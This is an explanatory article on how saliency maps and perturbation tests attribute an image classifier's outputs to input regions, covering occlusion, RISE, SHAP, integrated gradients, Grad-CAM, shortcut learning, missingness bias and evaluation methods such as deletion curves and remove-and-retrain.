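# Saliency maps and perturbation tests: how they show which inputs drive a neural network's output, and where they mislead

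## What a saliency map claims

A saliency map, also called a heat map or attribution map, is a picture that gives each part of an input an importance score for one output of a model. The part can be a pixel, a region or a piece on a chessboard. The input is most often a photograph, and the model a neural network that sorts photographs into classes. Software lays the scores over the photograph as colours. Doctors and engineers use these maps because a network gives an answer without reasons, and they want to know, for example, whether a network that reports skin cancer responded to the mole or to something else in the picture.

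Vision scientists also use the term "saliency map" for a map of where people look in a picture. They make these maps by recording people's gaze with an eye tracker or by writing programs that predict it, and the maps can be checked against the recorded gaze. A neural network's saliency map summarises a calculation rather than anyone's gaze. The common phrase that a network "looks at" a region takes its meaning from vision science.

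### From pixels to class scores

For a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers, three for every pixel. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number per class, the class score. In an example from Stanford's CS231n course (2025), a picture of 32 by 32 pixels makes 3,072 numbers, which the classifier turns into ten class scores. The simplest classifier computes each class score by multiplying every input number by a weight for that class and adding up the results. This classifier doesn't need a saliency map, because the size of the weights already shows which pixels matter (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*).

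Networks in practical use stack many layers, with steps in between that break this simple arithmetic. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern. The network then sets negative responses to zero, often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, and passes the result to the next layer of filters. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found filters that respond to corners in the second layer of such a network and to dog faces in the fourth. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and mixes information between patches in every layer, however far apart they are. In both designs, training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the class scores fit the labels, which give the class of each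 image but not the pixels the network should use.

A class score can be the raw number S_c for class c or the probability computed from it with the softmax formula, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where the sum runs over all classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman preferred the raw score, because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. Each saliency map is computed for one such number and therefore addresses one question. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) complain that the field has never agreed which question that should be. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be useless for telling a dog from a cat, so a map that highlights a patch of fur can be a good answer to the first question and a poor answer to the second.

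Two families of methods produce the maps. A perturbation method changes parts of the image, runs the network again and scores each part by how much the output changed. The simplest, occlusion, covers one region at a time with a uniform patch. Perturbation methods need a baseline, a value such as grey, black or blur that stands for the part being absent. The altered images may also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output for such images may mean little. A gradient method computes how fast the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the result for all pixels at once. However, the gradient does not measure the effect of larger changes, such as removing a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of both families, works through a case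 in which the output has levelled off near its maximum, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the feature would undo almost the whole prediction.

### Why a good test result does not reveal the cue

If a classifier labels 95% of its test photographs correctly, that is good evidence that it has not just memorised the training photographs, but very weak evidence about which cue it uses. Developers usually shuffle one collection of images, train on one part and test on the rest, so any coincidental link between a cue and a label ends up in both parts.

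*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these images equally well by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the stars and moons no longer appeared only in those positions. It had learned to use position, and testing it on more images with the original arrangement would never have revealed this.

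Position here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but not where the model will be used. Geirhos and colleagues also use the word for the decision rule that relies on such a cue. The cue can be a real pattern rather than an error in the data. Cows stand on grass most of the time, so a network that detects grass will do well on cows except when they are photographed somewhere else, such as on a beach.

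In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shortcut harms a network's performance, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained "shortcut networks" on photographs with a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They trained other networks on photographs where half of each species carried the watermark, and a third group on photographs without watermarks. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The shortcut networks scored 0.92 on photographs with the same uneven split of watermarks as their training data, and 0.86 on photographs without watermarks. They scored 0.79 when cats and dogs carried the watermark equally often, because the watermark shifted each marked cat's score slightly towards "dog".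 The networks trained on the balanced collection scored about 0.89 on all three test sets. A team that followed the usual practice of testing each network only on data like its own training data would have judged the shortcut networks the best.

### One ruler, three claims

So test accuracy will not reveal the cue, and people turn to a saliency map. Take an invented photograph: a mole in the middle, a ruler along the lower edge. (Dermatology has a real ruler case too, but an invented one is easier to take apart.) The network labels the mole malignant, and the map colours the ruler bright red. A viewer may take the red to mean any of the following:

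- dependence: the output would change if this region changed;
- learning: the network has learned that this feature, a ruler, predicts malignancy;
- recognition: the network reasons about the object that a person sees there, a ruler, as a thing for measuring.

These sound like one claim in three wordings. They are not, and each can be true while the other two are false.

A network's output can depend on an input that carries no information about the label but helps to correct another input that does. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Suppose that rulers lay beside harmless and malignant moles equally often in the training photographs, so that a ruler predicts nothing. The ruler's white plastic looks yellow under a yellow lamp, and the network uses the amount of yellow to correct the colour of the mole. Erasing the ruler removes this correction and changes the score. The output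 therefore depends on the ruler, but the network has learned no link between rulers and cancer, and a white card would work just as well. Clark and colleagues stress that the best possible model has to use suppressors where they exist, so relying on one does not make a model bad.

A network can learn that rulers predict malignancy even if its output for a particular photograph doesn't depend on the ruler. Suppose the clinic placed rulers mainly beside suspicious moles, and doctors also circled those moles in ink. The network learned both associations, but its score depends only on whichever sign is stronger, which in this photograph is the ink. Erasing the ruler therefore leaves the score unchanged. The network may also respond to rulers without recognizing them as rulers. It may detect a row of evenly spaced dark ticks, in which case it would respond to a comb too.

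An example of recognition without the others is a little harder to construct. Rulers are again equally common beside both kinds of mole. The network identifies the ruler, reads its scale and works out the mole's width, as a dermatologist would. When there is no ruler, it works out the width by assuming the usual camera distance. This photo was taken from that distance, so both methods give the same width, and erasing the ruler doesn't change the output. Such a network may be far-fetched, but the red patch on the map doesn't rule it out.

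Real maps can also highlight a region that the network never learned to use as a cue. Clark and colleagues drew maps for all their cat-and-dog networks with five methods, all of them gradient methods or close relatives. In photographs with a watermark, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance, even for networks trained without watermarks. Whether the watermark had predicted the species in training or had appeared equally often on both explained at most 3% of the variation in these scores. Scores were slightly higher when the watermark had predicted the species, but the difference was far too small for a viewer to spot. With these methods, a bright watermark on the map is therefore poor evidence that the network had learned to use watermarks. The experiment did not include occlusion, so it does not show whether perturbation methods have the same problem.

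Viewers can easily read a saliency map as evidence that the network recognises an object, because they recognise the object themselves. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* reproduces an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. A map for a photograph of a real guitar might well colour the guitar, and the viewer would conclude that the network has learned what a guitar is, when it has only learned some pattern that guitars contain. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result just as well. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) prints the map of a correctly classified handwritten 4, bright along the stem and the cross-bar, and takes it to confirm that the network "has learned a semantically meaningful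 feature detector". That may be true, but the stem and the cross-bar are also where the ink is, so a plain edge filter, which contains no knowledge of digits, would mark them too.

Even claims about how the output depends on an input need some care. Sarpong and Commey list interpretations they found in published applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's importance score. No standard method supports that interpretation without strong extra assumptions.

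### The missing answer key

For a real network on real photographs, there are no correct maps to check a saliency map against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an X-ray example. Suppose that every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and that the network learns to rely on the cross. A faithful map would highlight the cross. A doctor who expected the tumour would call that map bad and prefer a false one that highlighted the tumour.

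The right map depends on what the network does, which nobody knows beforehand. Anyone with the weights can rerun the calculation exactly, but there is no agreed way to translate millions of multiplications into a statement about regions of a photograph.

Two substitutes for a known correct map are common, and both are flawed. One is to have people outline the object and check whether the map falls inside the outline. Sarpong and Commey object that this measures plausibility (agreement with a human) rather than faithfulness (agreement with the model). If a network classifies birds partly by the trees behind them, a faithful map should highlight the trees too. The other substitute is a score that needs no outline. Average Drop, for instance, dims the image wherever the map is low and measures how far the probability of the class falls. Domeniconi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs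 with a nonsense map that had the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and it scored about as well as the real methods. The real methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison of six of them in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because the methods compute different quantities, but a viewer with two conflicting maps of the same mole still has no correct map to check them against.

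Researchers can test the network without the map by making an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one thing in the input to find out whether the model uses it. Suppose a network correctly classifies 180 of 200 harmless moles as harmless. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases it classifies correctly, is 90%. Researchers then add a ruler to each of the 200 photographs and change nothing else, and the network classifies only 120 of the moles as harmless. Its specificity has dropped to 60%, and the ruler is the only possible cause.

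This shows that the network's output depends on the ruler in these photographs. It also suggests that the network learned to associate rulers with malignancy, because the output shifted overwhelmingly towards "malignant", which would not be expected if the network used white plastic to correct colours. The evidence would be stronger if the same rulers did not change the specificity of a second network, trained on a collection with rulers in both benign and malignant images. That would show that the first network learned the association from its data. Testing whether the network recognises rulers in particular would require inserting other objects, such as a comb or a blank white strip. However, a badly pasted ruler is itself an out-of-distribution input, and the network may be responding to the pasting.

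Researchers can test saliency maps on data built so that they know in advance which inputs matter. Domeniconi and colleagues put coloured circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, drawing the backgrounds for every shape from the same pool. The background therefore couldn't help identify the shape, and since the networks still reached about 99% accuracy, any importance a map gave to the background had to be a mistake. The data don't show which parts of a shape a network uses, such as a triangle's corners or its sides. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which researchers insert a known cue word into the training texts as a shortcut, verify that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether the saliency method ranks that word near the top. Verifying the model's reliance on the cue is essential because a model may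 ignore it, in which case a map that leaves it out is correct.

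## Covering parts of a photograph with a grey square

The best-known occlusion experiment comes from the paper in which Zeiler and Fergus also described their dog-face filters. They wanted to know whether a network that labels a photograph correctly has located the object or has only used its surroundings. Their network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a public collection. They slid a grey square across each of three test photographs and ran the network again at every position. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the activity of the fifth-layer filter that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

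In the first photograph, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In the second, of a car, the most active filter responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. In the third, which contained several objects, the most active filter responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class fell when the square covered the dog. Because the class score combines many filters, guessing the important region from the most active one would have been wrong in two of the three photographs.

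Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects, but three photographs are limited evidence. The photographs show that the output depended on the dog's face and the car's wheel, so the network did not use only the background in those pictures, but they don't show whether it recognised the dog as a dog.

Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network represents parts of a face consistently across photographs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, hid the same part of the face in each, and noted which of the network's internal values rose and which fell. They then measured how often these directions differed between dogs. In layer five the disagreement score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 when they hid random parts. So the network had some consistent way of representing an eye, although its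 training labels did not include eyes. The result for the nose is uncertain because there were only five dogs, and in layer seven the difference between face parts and random parts had almost disappeared.

### The procedure and its cost

Occlusion is a subtraction. If x is the photograph, f(x) the class score and R the region under the square, the importance score of R is

s(R) = f(x) − f(x with R replaced by the baseline).

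The software first runs the network on the uncovered photograph. It then places the square over the top left corner, runs the network again, and subtracts the new output from the original to get that region's score. It repeats this row by row, moving the square by a fixed number of pixels (the stride) each time. A score is positive if covering the region lowered the output and negative if it raised the output. For example, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, blurred a box around a truck's back bumper, and the probability of the truck's class rose from 0.717 to 0.850, which gives the bumper a score of −0.133.

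The procedure requires many runs of the network but no access to its weights. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) tested occlusion on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, using a square of 64 by 64 pixels and a stride of 8. The square has (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in total, so each map takes 442 runs, including one on the uncovered photograph. A stride of 4 would need 1,681 positions, and a stride of 1 would need 25,921. A gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass per map.

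A short stride makes the map look more detailed than it is. If the output depends on a single small spot, every 64-pixel square that covers the spot lowers the score, so the spot appears on the map as a patch about 64 pixels wide, whatever the stride. Smaller squares locate the spot better, but they may hide too little to change the output. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that a good classifier can usually use the surroundings to compensate for a tiny blurred region, so a map made with very small squares may be almost blank over an object that the output depends on entirely. There is no correct square size, and a map made with only one size partly reflects that choice.

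### Two cues, either of which is enough

No choice of size helps with the following problem, as long as the square hides one thing at a time. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a photograph contains cue A (a ruler) or cue B (an ink circle), and 0 if it contains neither. The photograph contains both. The four possible outputs are:

- both visible: 1
- only A visible: 1
- only B visible: 1
- neither visible: 0

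Covering A leaves B visible, so the output stays at 1 and s(A) = 1 − 1 = 0. In the same way, s(B) = 0. The map is blank, even though A and B are the only parts of the photograph that affect the output.

Shapley values avoid this. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. If we start with neither cue and add them one at a time, whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each cue contributes (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

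For n features the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. With two cues, S is either empty or contains just the other cue, and both weights are 1/2. So φ_A = 1/2 × (1 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/2. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the output with both cues and the output with neither.

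If the network is changed to output 1 only when both cues are present, covering either one drops the output to 0, so occlusion gives each cue a score of 1. The Shapley values are still 1/2 each, so a doctor who saw only those values could not tell whether erasing the ruler would change the diagnosis. Occlusion measures that directly. The simplest way to distinguish the two networks is to cover A, then B, then both together.

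### Hiding many regions at once

The Shapley formula needs the output for every possible set of features. A photograph cut into 196 patches has 2^196 such sets, or about 10^59. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named Shapley values used in this way SHAP and described two methods of estimating them. The older method puts the patches in a random order, reveals them one by one, credits each with the change in output when it appears, and averages over many orders. Each order takes 197 runs of the network.

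Their own method, Kernel SHAP, runs the network on random sets of patches and fits a linear model with one coefficient per patch. The weight of a set in this fit is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four patches, a set of one or three gets a weight of 1/4, and a set of two gets 1/8. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values, and they report that the fit needs fewer runs than random orders for similar precision. They also proved that no other way of adding up credit satisfies three conditions together: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes so that it contributes more.

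That proof doesn't specify what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the features in S, but approximate it by filling in the other features as if all features were independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two definitions give different Shapley values whenever the features are not independent. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a photograph contains a ruler and 0 otherwise, and rulers and ink circles always appear together, in half of all photographs. Under the first definition, revealing the ink alone raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because ink implies a ruler. Ruler and ink then get 1/4 each, although the network ignores ink. Under the second, the ruler gets 1/2 and the ink gets 0, but the calculation uses photographs with ink and no ruler, which never occur in the data. The second definition is the right one for finding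 out what the output depends on, though it relies on unnatural inputs.

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides random parts of the photograph and averages the masks according to the output. It works as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid with smooth transitions to slightly more than the size of the photograph, and cut out a piece of the right size at a random offset.
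3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, which darkens the cells set to 0.
4. Run the network and multiply the mask by the resulting class probability.
5. After several thousand masks, add up the results and divide by the number of masks times the average mask value.

If we ignore the masks' smooth transitions, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows. The grid is coarse because masks drawn pixel by pixel could change the output erratically, and there would be too many of them to sample well. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and still found noise in some maps.

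In the example with two sufficient cues, RISE gives A and B a score of 1 each, because keeping either one guarantees an output of 1. An irrelevant pixel gets 3/4, because a random mask keeps at least one cue three times out of four. RISE therefore scores both cues higher than irrelevant pixels, but only by 1/4, so a score well above zero doesn't mean that a pixel matters.

"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" includes a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which supports the claim that this sheep raised the score for "cow". The paper suggests that the training data may have contained few black sheep. Recolouring the sheep in the photograph or counting the black sheep in the training data would test this guess.

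Fong and Vedaldi let the computer search for a mask instead of averaging random ones. Their mask m has a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete) for every pixel, and the search minimises

λ × (total amount deleted) + f(x with m applied).

The first term penalises large deletions and the second penalises a high class score, so the search finds a small deletion that destroys the prediction. It starts from a round mask and uses the gradient to adjust it over 300 steps, so it needs access to the network's internals, unlike occlusion and RISE. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the reverse search, for the smallest part of the photograph that preserves the score. If the photograph contains two cues and either is enough for the prediction, the deletion search has to remove both, while the preservation search keeps only one of them, and which one it keeps is arbitrary.

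In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" shows a jar of sauce and a spoon. The mask deleted the spoon. This surprised them, so they edited the photograph by hand and found that covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar. They then looked at some of the training images for the class, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars. The edits confirmed that the output depended on the spoon in this photograph, but their look through some training images was the only evidence that the network had learned to treat spoons as a sign of chocolate sauce.

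### When the covering itself changes the prediction

All these methods assume that a covered region gives the network no information. But a grey square is also a shape with four sharp edges, which few training photographs contain, so the covered photograph is an out-of-distribution input. When the label of a half-covered Pomeranian changes to "tennis ball", a ball in the picture explains the change. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reports a stranger case, an occlusion test in which a network confused an Afghan hound with an ice lolly, and recommends further investigation. The score for "Afghan hound" could have dropped because the square hid something important or because it made the photograph resemble something else.

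Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the second effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and gave the photographs to a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. With half of each photograph covered at random, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which is understandable for a picture full of black squares. With a quarter covered, most of its labels already had little to do with the original content. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least important patches first.

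This missingness bias also affected the maps. Jain and colleagues tested this with LIME, a method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the outputs. They made maps for the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed hardly more than random maps would have, and a viewer who saw only the black-fill version could not have known that other colours gave different results.

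The bias should hurt some methods more than others. RISE darkens about half the photograph every time, and every Shapley ordering begins with almost everything hidden, whereas a single 64-pixel square covers 8% of a 224-pixel photograph. Zeiler and Fergus's results should therefore be less affected than the experiment on black patches might suggest, but they could still be biased. An easy check is to place the same square over an empty part of the background. If the score falls there too, part of the fall over the dog's face probably comes from the square.

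The easiest remedy is to change the fill. A blur has no sharp edges, and Fong and Vedaldi preferred it after constant colours and noise had given them misleading masks. For a photograph with a pole, the optimised mask had left the pole alone and drawn sharp artificial patterns in the sky, which lowered the score just as well. On another photograph, even a combination of all three fills produced swirls along the rim of a cup, so they also had to shift the mask randomly during the search and force it to be smooth. In a test on 5,000 photographs, the masks they found with blur also lowered the scores when they filled the deleted region with a constant colour or with noise. However, blur leaves colours and rough outlines in place, so it can underrate a region if the network relied on its colour.

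A generative model can instead fill the covered area with something plausible, so that the result looks more like a photograph. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, warn that these methods are complex and can add artefacts. The model may also restore the cue, for example by giving a Pomeranian a new face where the old one was covered. The output then stays high and the face appears unimportant. One way to avoid this is to choose the replacement deliberately. *GANMEX* (2020) uses a generative model to make a baseline that belongs to a different class, so the question becomes why the network chose one class rather than the other. In its tests, occlusion with such baselines did best overall, ahead of methods that used plain zeros.

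Vision transformers allow a cleaner solution, because they can run with some of their patches left out. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer with half its patches dropped spread its predictions evenly over the classes, as it should, and usually kept its original label. Convolutional networks need a complete image, so for those they blacked out a random half of the patches in the training photographs. This largely removed the bias, and LIME maps of the retrained network did better than random ones in a deletion test. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. It also produces a different network, so a map of the new network may not apply to the one a hospital already uses.

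Sridhar and colleagues argue that most of this effort may be unnecessary. They begin with a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant patches, the label flips to "healthy" although the tumour is still visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often a network predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the frequencies match. Their correction, MCal, leaves the network alone and changes only its raw class scores z:

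corrected scores = Wz + b.

The correction uses a matrix W and a vector b, fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input. With two classes, W and b contain six numbers in total, and the fitting cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A separate correction is recommended for each degree of masking.

In tests on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often left less bias than retraining, though retraining did better on the brain scans. On those scans, LIME and SHAP also ranked regions better after the correction, as measured by whether the top regions alone preserved the prediction. These results are good evidence that much of the bias is a fairly uniform push towards certain classes. However, the correction receives only the class scores, not the picture. It is fitted to give the original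 label even when the mask hides the tumour and "healthy" would be a reasonable answer. Matching class frequencies also doesn't guarantee that individual predictions are right. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, so the correction can overfit unless its users restrict it.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Real photographs come with no record of which pixels the network relied on, so Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that alter the photograph in the order the map ranks its pixels. The deletion test removes pixels a few at a time, from the highest importance score to the lowest, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve. If the probability stays at 1 until 10% of the pixels are gone and then drops to 0, the area is 0.1. A good map should rank the decisive pixels first, so a smaller area is better. The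 insertion test starts from a blurred photograph and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

They applied both tests to maps for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, including maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient method:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
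| Occlusion with a 64-pixel square | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The fill also affects insertion and deletion tests. Petsiuk and colleagues note that pixels restored to a plain canvas can form an oval, which a network may label "balloon", so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because blurring small regions hardly lowered the probability. A constant colour makes the curve fall faster, but it brings back the missingness bias. A low area under the deletion curve can mean that the map ranks the important pixels highest, or that deleting pixels in that order creates artificial edges that quickly lower the probability. RISE also darkens pixels to make its maps, so the deletion test may favour it.

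Jain and colleagues removed the regions of photographs ranked highest by four kinds of LIME map: the network's own, one from a network of the same design trained from a different random start, one from a different type of network, and a random one. For the ResNet-50, removing these regions changed the predictions at about the same rate whichever map was used, so the test could not distinguish the network's own map from a random one. For the transformer with dropped patches, using the network's own map changed the predictions at a clearly higher rate than using the others.

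### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the ambiguity by retraining. In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they used a saliency method to compute a map for every photograph in the training and test sets. They replaced the 10% of pixels ranked highest in each photograph with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and measured its accuracy. They then did the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Because the training and test photographs were altered in the same way, if the new network's accuracy fell, the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest did not.

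One control experiment gives strong evidence that ordinary deletion tests are biased. Researchers removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs at random. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while one trained on the reduced photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, and most of the first network's drop came from testing it on pictures unlike those it had trained on.

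Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of three gradient-based saliency methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. The three basic methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad, a popular refinement that averages several noisy versions of a map, did worse than a single map. Two other ways of combining noisy maps, averaging their squares and taking their variance, clearly beat the random choice. The experiment did not include occlusion, RISE or optimised masks, so its results don't extend to them.

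ROAR requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repetitions, which meant training a network 120 times. For that reason, it used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, instead of ImageNet.

A deeper problem is that ROAR scores a map of one network by the accuracy of other networks. In the example with two sufficient cues, a map that ranks only the ruler highly correctly identifies one of them. If all the rulers are removed, the new network learns from the ink circles and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues knew about this problem and recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at higher levels of removal, once all the redundant cues are gone.

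Their artificial example also shows how ROAR can miss real dependence. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label, and they deliberately ranked the other twelve as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, it stayed level until all twelve were gone, which they took as proof that retraining gives the right result. But their formula adds a shared noise term to all 16 features. A linear model can use the twelve features to subtract this noise from the other four, which makes them suppressors, like the white ruler under the yellow lamp. The first model's output did depend on them, so its early loss of accuracy was at least partly genuine. ROAR measures which features carry information that a new model would miss, and these may not be the features the existing model uses.

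If a map marks the whole outline of every tennis ball, removing those pixels leaves a round grey hole, and the new network can learn that round holes mean "tennis ball". Accuracy then stays high, so the map scores badly even though it marked the right pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates that the shape of the mask alone can leak the class and strongly distort the result. Its remedy, ROAD, fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that the network can't detect the shape. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another variant, Eval-X, which trains its network on photographs with a random half of the pixels hidden. These holes are unrelated to the class, so the network can't learn the label from them during training.

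A map's smoothness also affects its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than its own method, which produces more detailed maps. Smoothing the detailed maps removed the difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that blurry maps score better in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a finished map can improve its score without adding any information about the network.

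## Maps that survive the loss of everything the network learned

Gradient methods don't cover parts of the photograph with grey squares, which can distort the network's output. They calculate each pixel's importance score from the network's weights instead. With some popular methods, the saliency maps hardly change when researchers replace those weights with random numbers, even though this erases everything the network learned. Other researchers have since found real faults in the experiments that showed this, but the methods' formulas explain the result.

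### How gradient methods calculate their scores

The plain gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to every input number:

E(x) = ∂S_c/∂x.

If the derivative for a pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who drew such maps for convolutional networks in 2013, took the largest absolute derivative among a pixel's three colour channels. Their maps therefore show how strongly the score responds to a pixel, but not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower it.

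A one-line function reproduces the problem of an output that has levelled off, which researchers call saturation:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which can help in other cases but gives 2 × 0 = 0 here.

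Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i] dα.

With a black baseline, the path is a series of copies of the photograph, from completely dark to full brightness. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With any number of pixels, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), because each small step along the path changes the output by the sum of the pixels' contributions.

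The method also handles two cues when either is enough. For f(a, b) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) at a = b = 1, the plain gradient and occlusion both give each cue 0. Integrated gradients gives each cue 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. However, the method multiplies each pixel's integral by the difference between the pixel's values in the photograph and the baseline, so a pixel with the same value in both always scores 0. With a black baseline, it can therefore never mark a black pixel, even if the output depends on a dog's black nose.

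SmoothGrad tackles the graininess of gradient maps. It adds random noise g_i to the photograph N times, makes a map each time and takes the average:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σ_i E(x + g_i).

This also helps a little with saturation. In the one-line example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes x below 1 about 16% of the time, so the averaged gradient is about 0.16 instead of 0.

Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. That pass carries a signal down from the class score, and the signal at each unit is the derivative of the score with respect to that unit. On the way back, ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU (the step that sets negative responses to zero) whose unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal is negative:

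R^l = R^(l+1) if R^(l+1) > 0 and f^l > 0, and otherwise 0,

where f^l is the unit's activity and R the signal. It thus discards all evidence that a unit counts against the class. Suppose that S = h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ both equal max(0, x), and x = 1. The true gradient is 1 − 2 = −1, so raising x lowers the score. Guided backpropagation drops the −2 and returns +1. Its maps look clean and sharp, but they are no longer derivatives of the class score.

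Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. That layer holds many channels A^k, each of which is a small grid with one filter's response at every position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the Z positions of a channel to get the channel's weight, and then adds up the weighted channels:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

For a ResNet-50 and a photograph 224 pixels wide, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, which produces soft blobs. If a blob covers both the edge of a mole and the end of a ruler, a viewer can't tell which mattered. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the blobs by the map from guided backpropagation to recover fine detail.

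### Random weights and random labels

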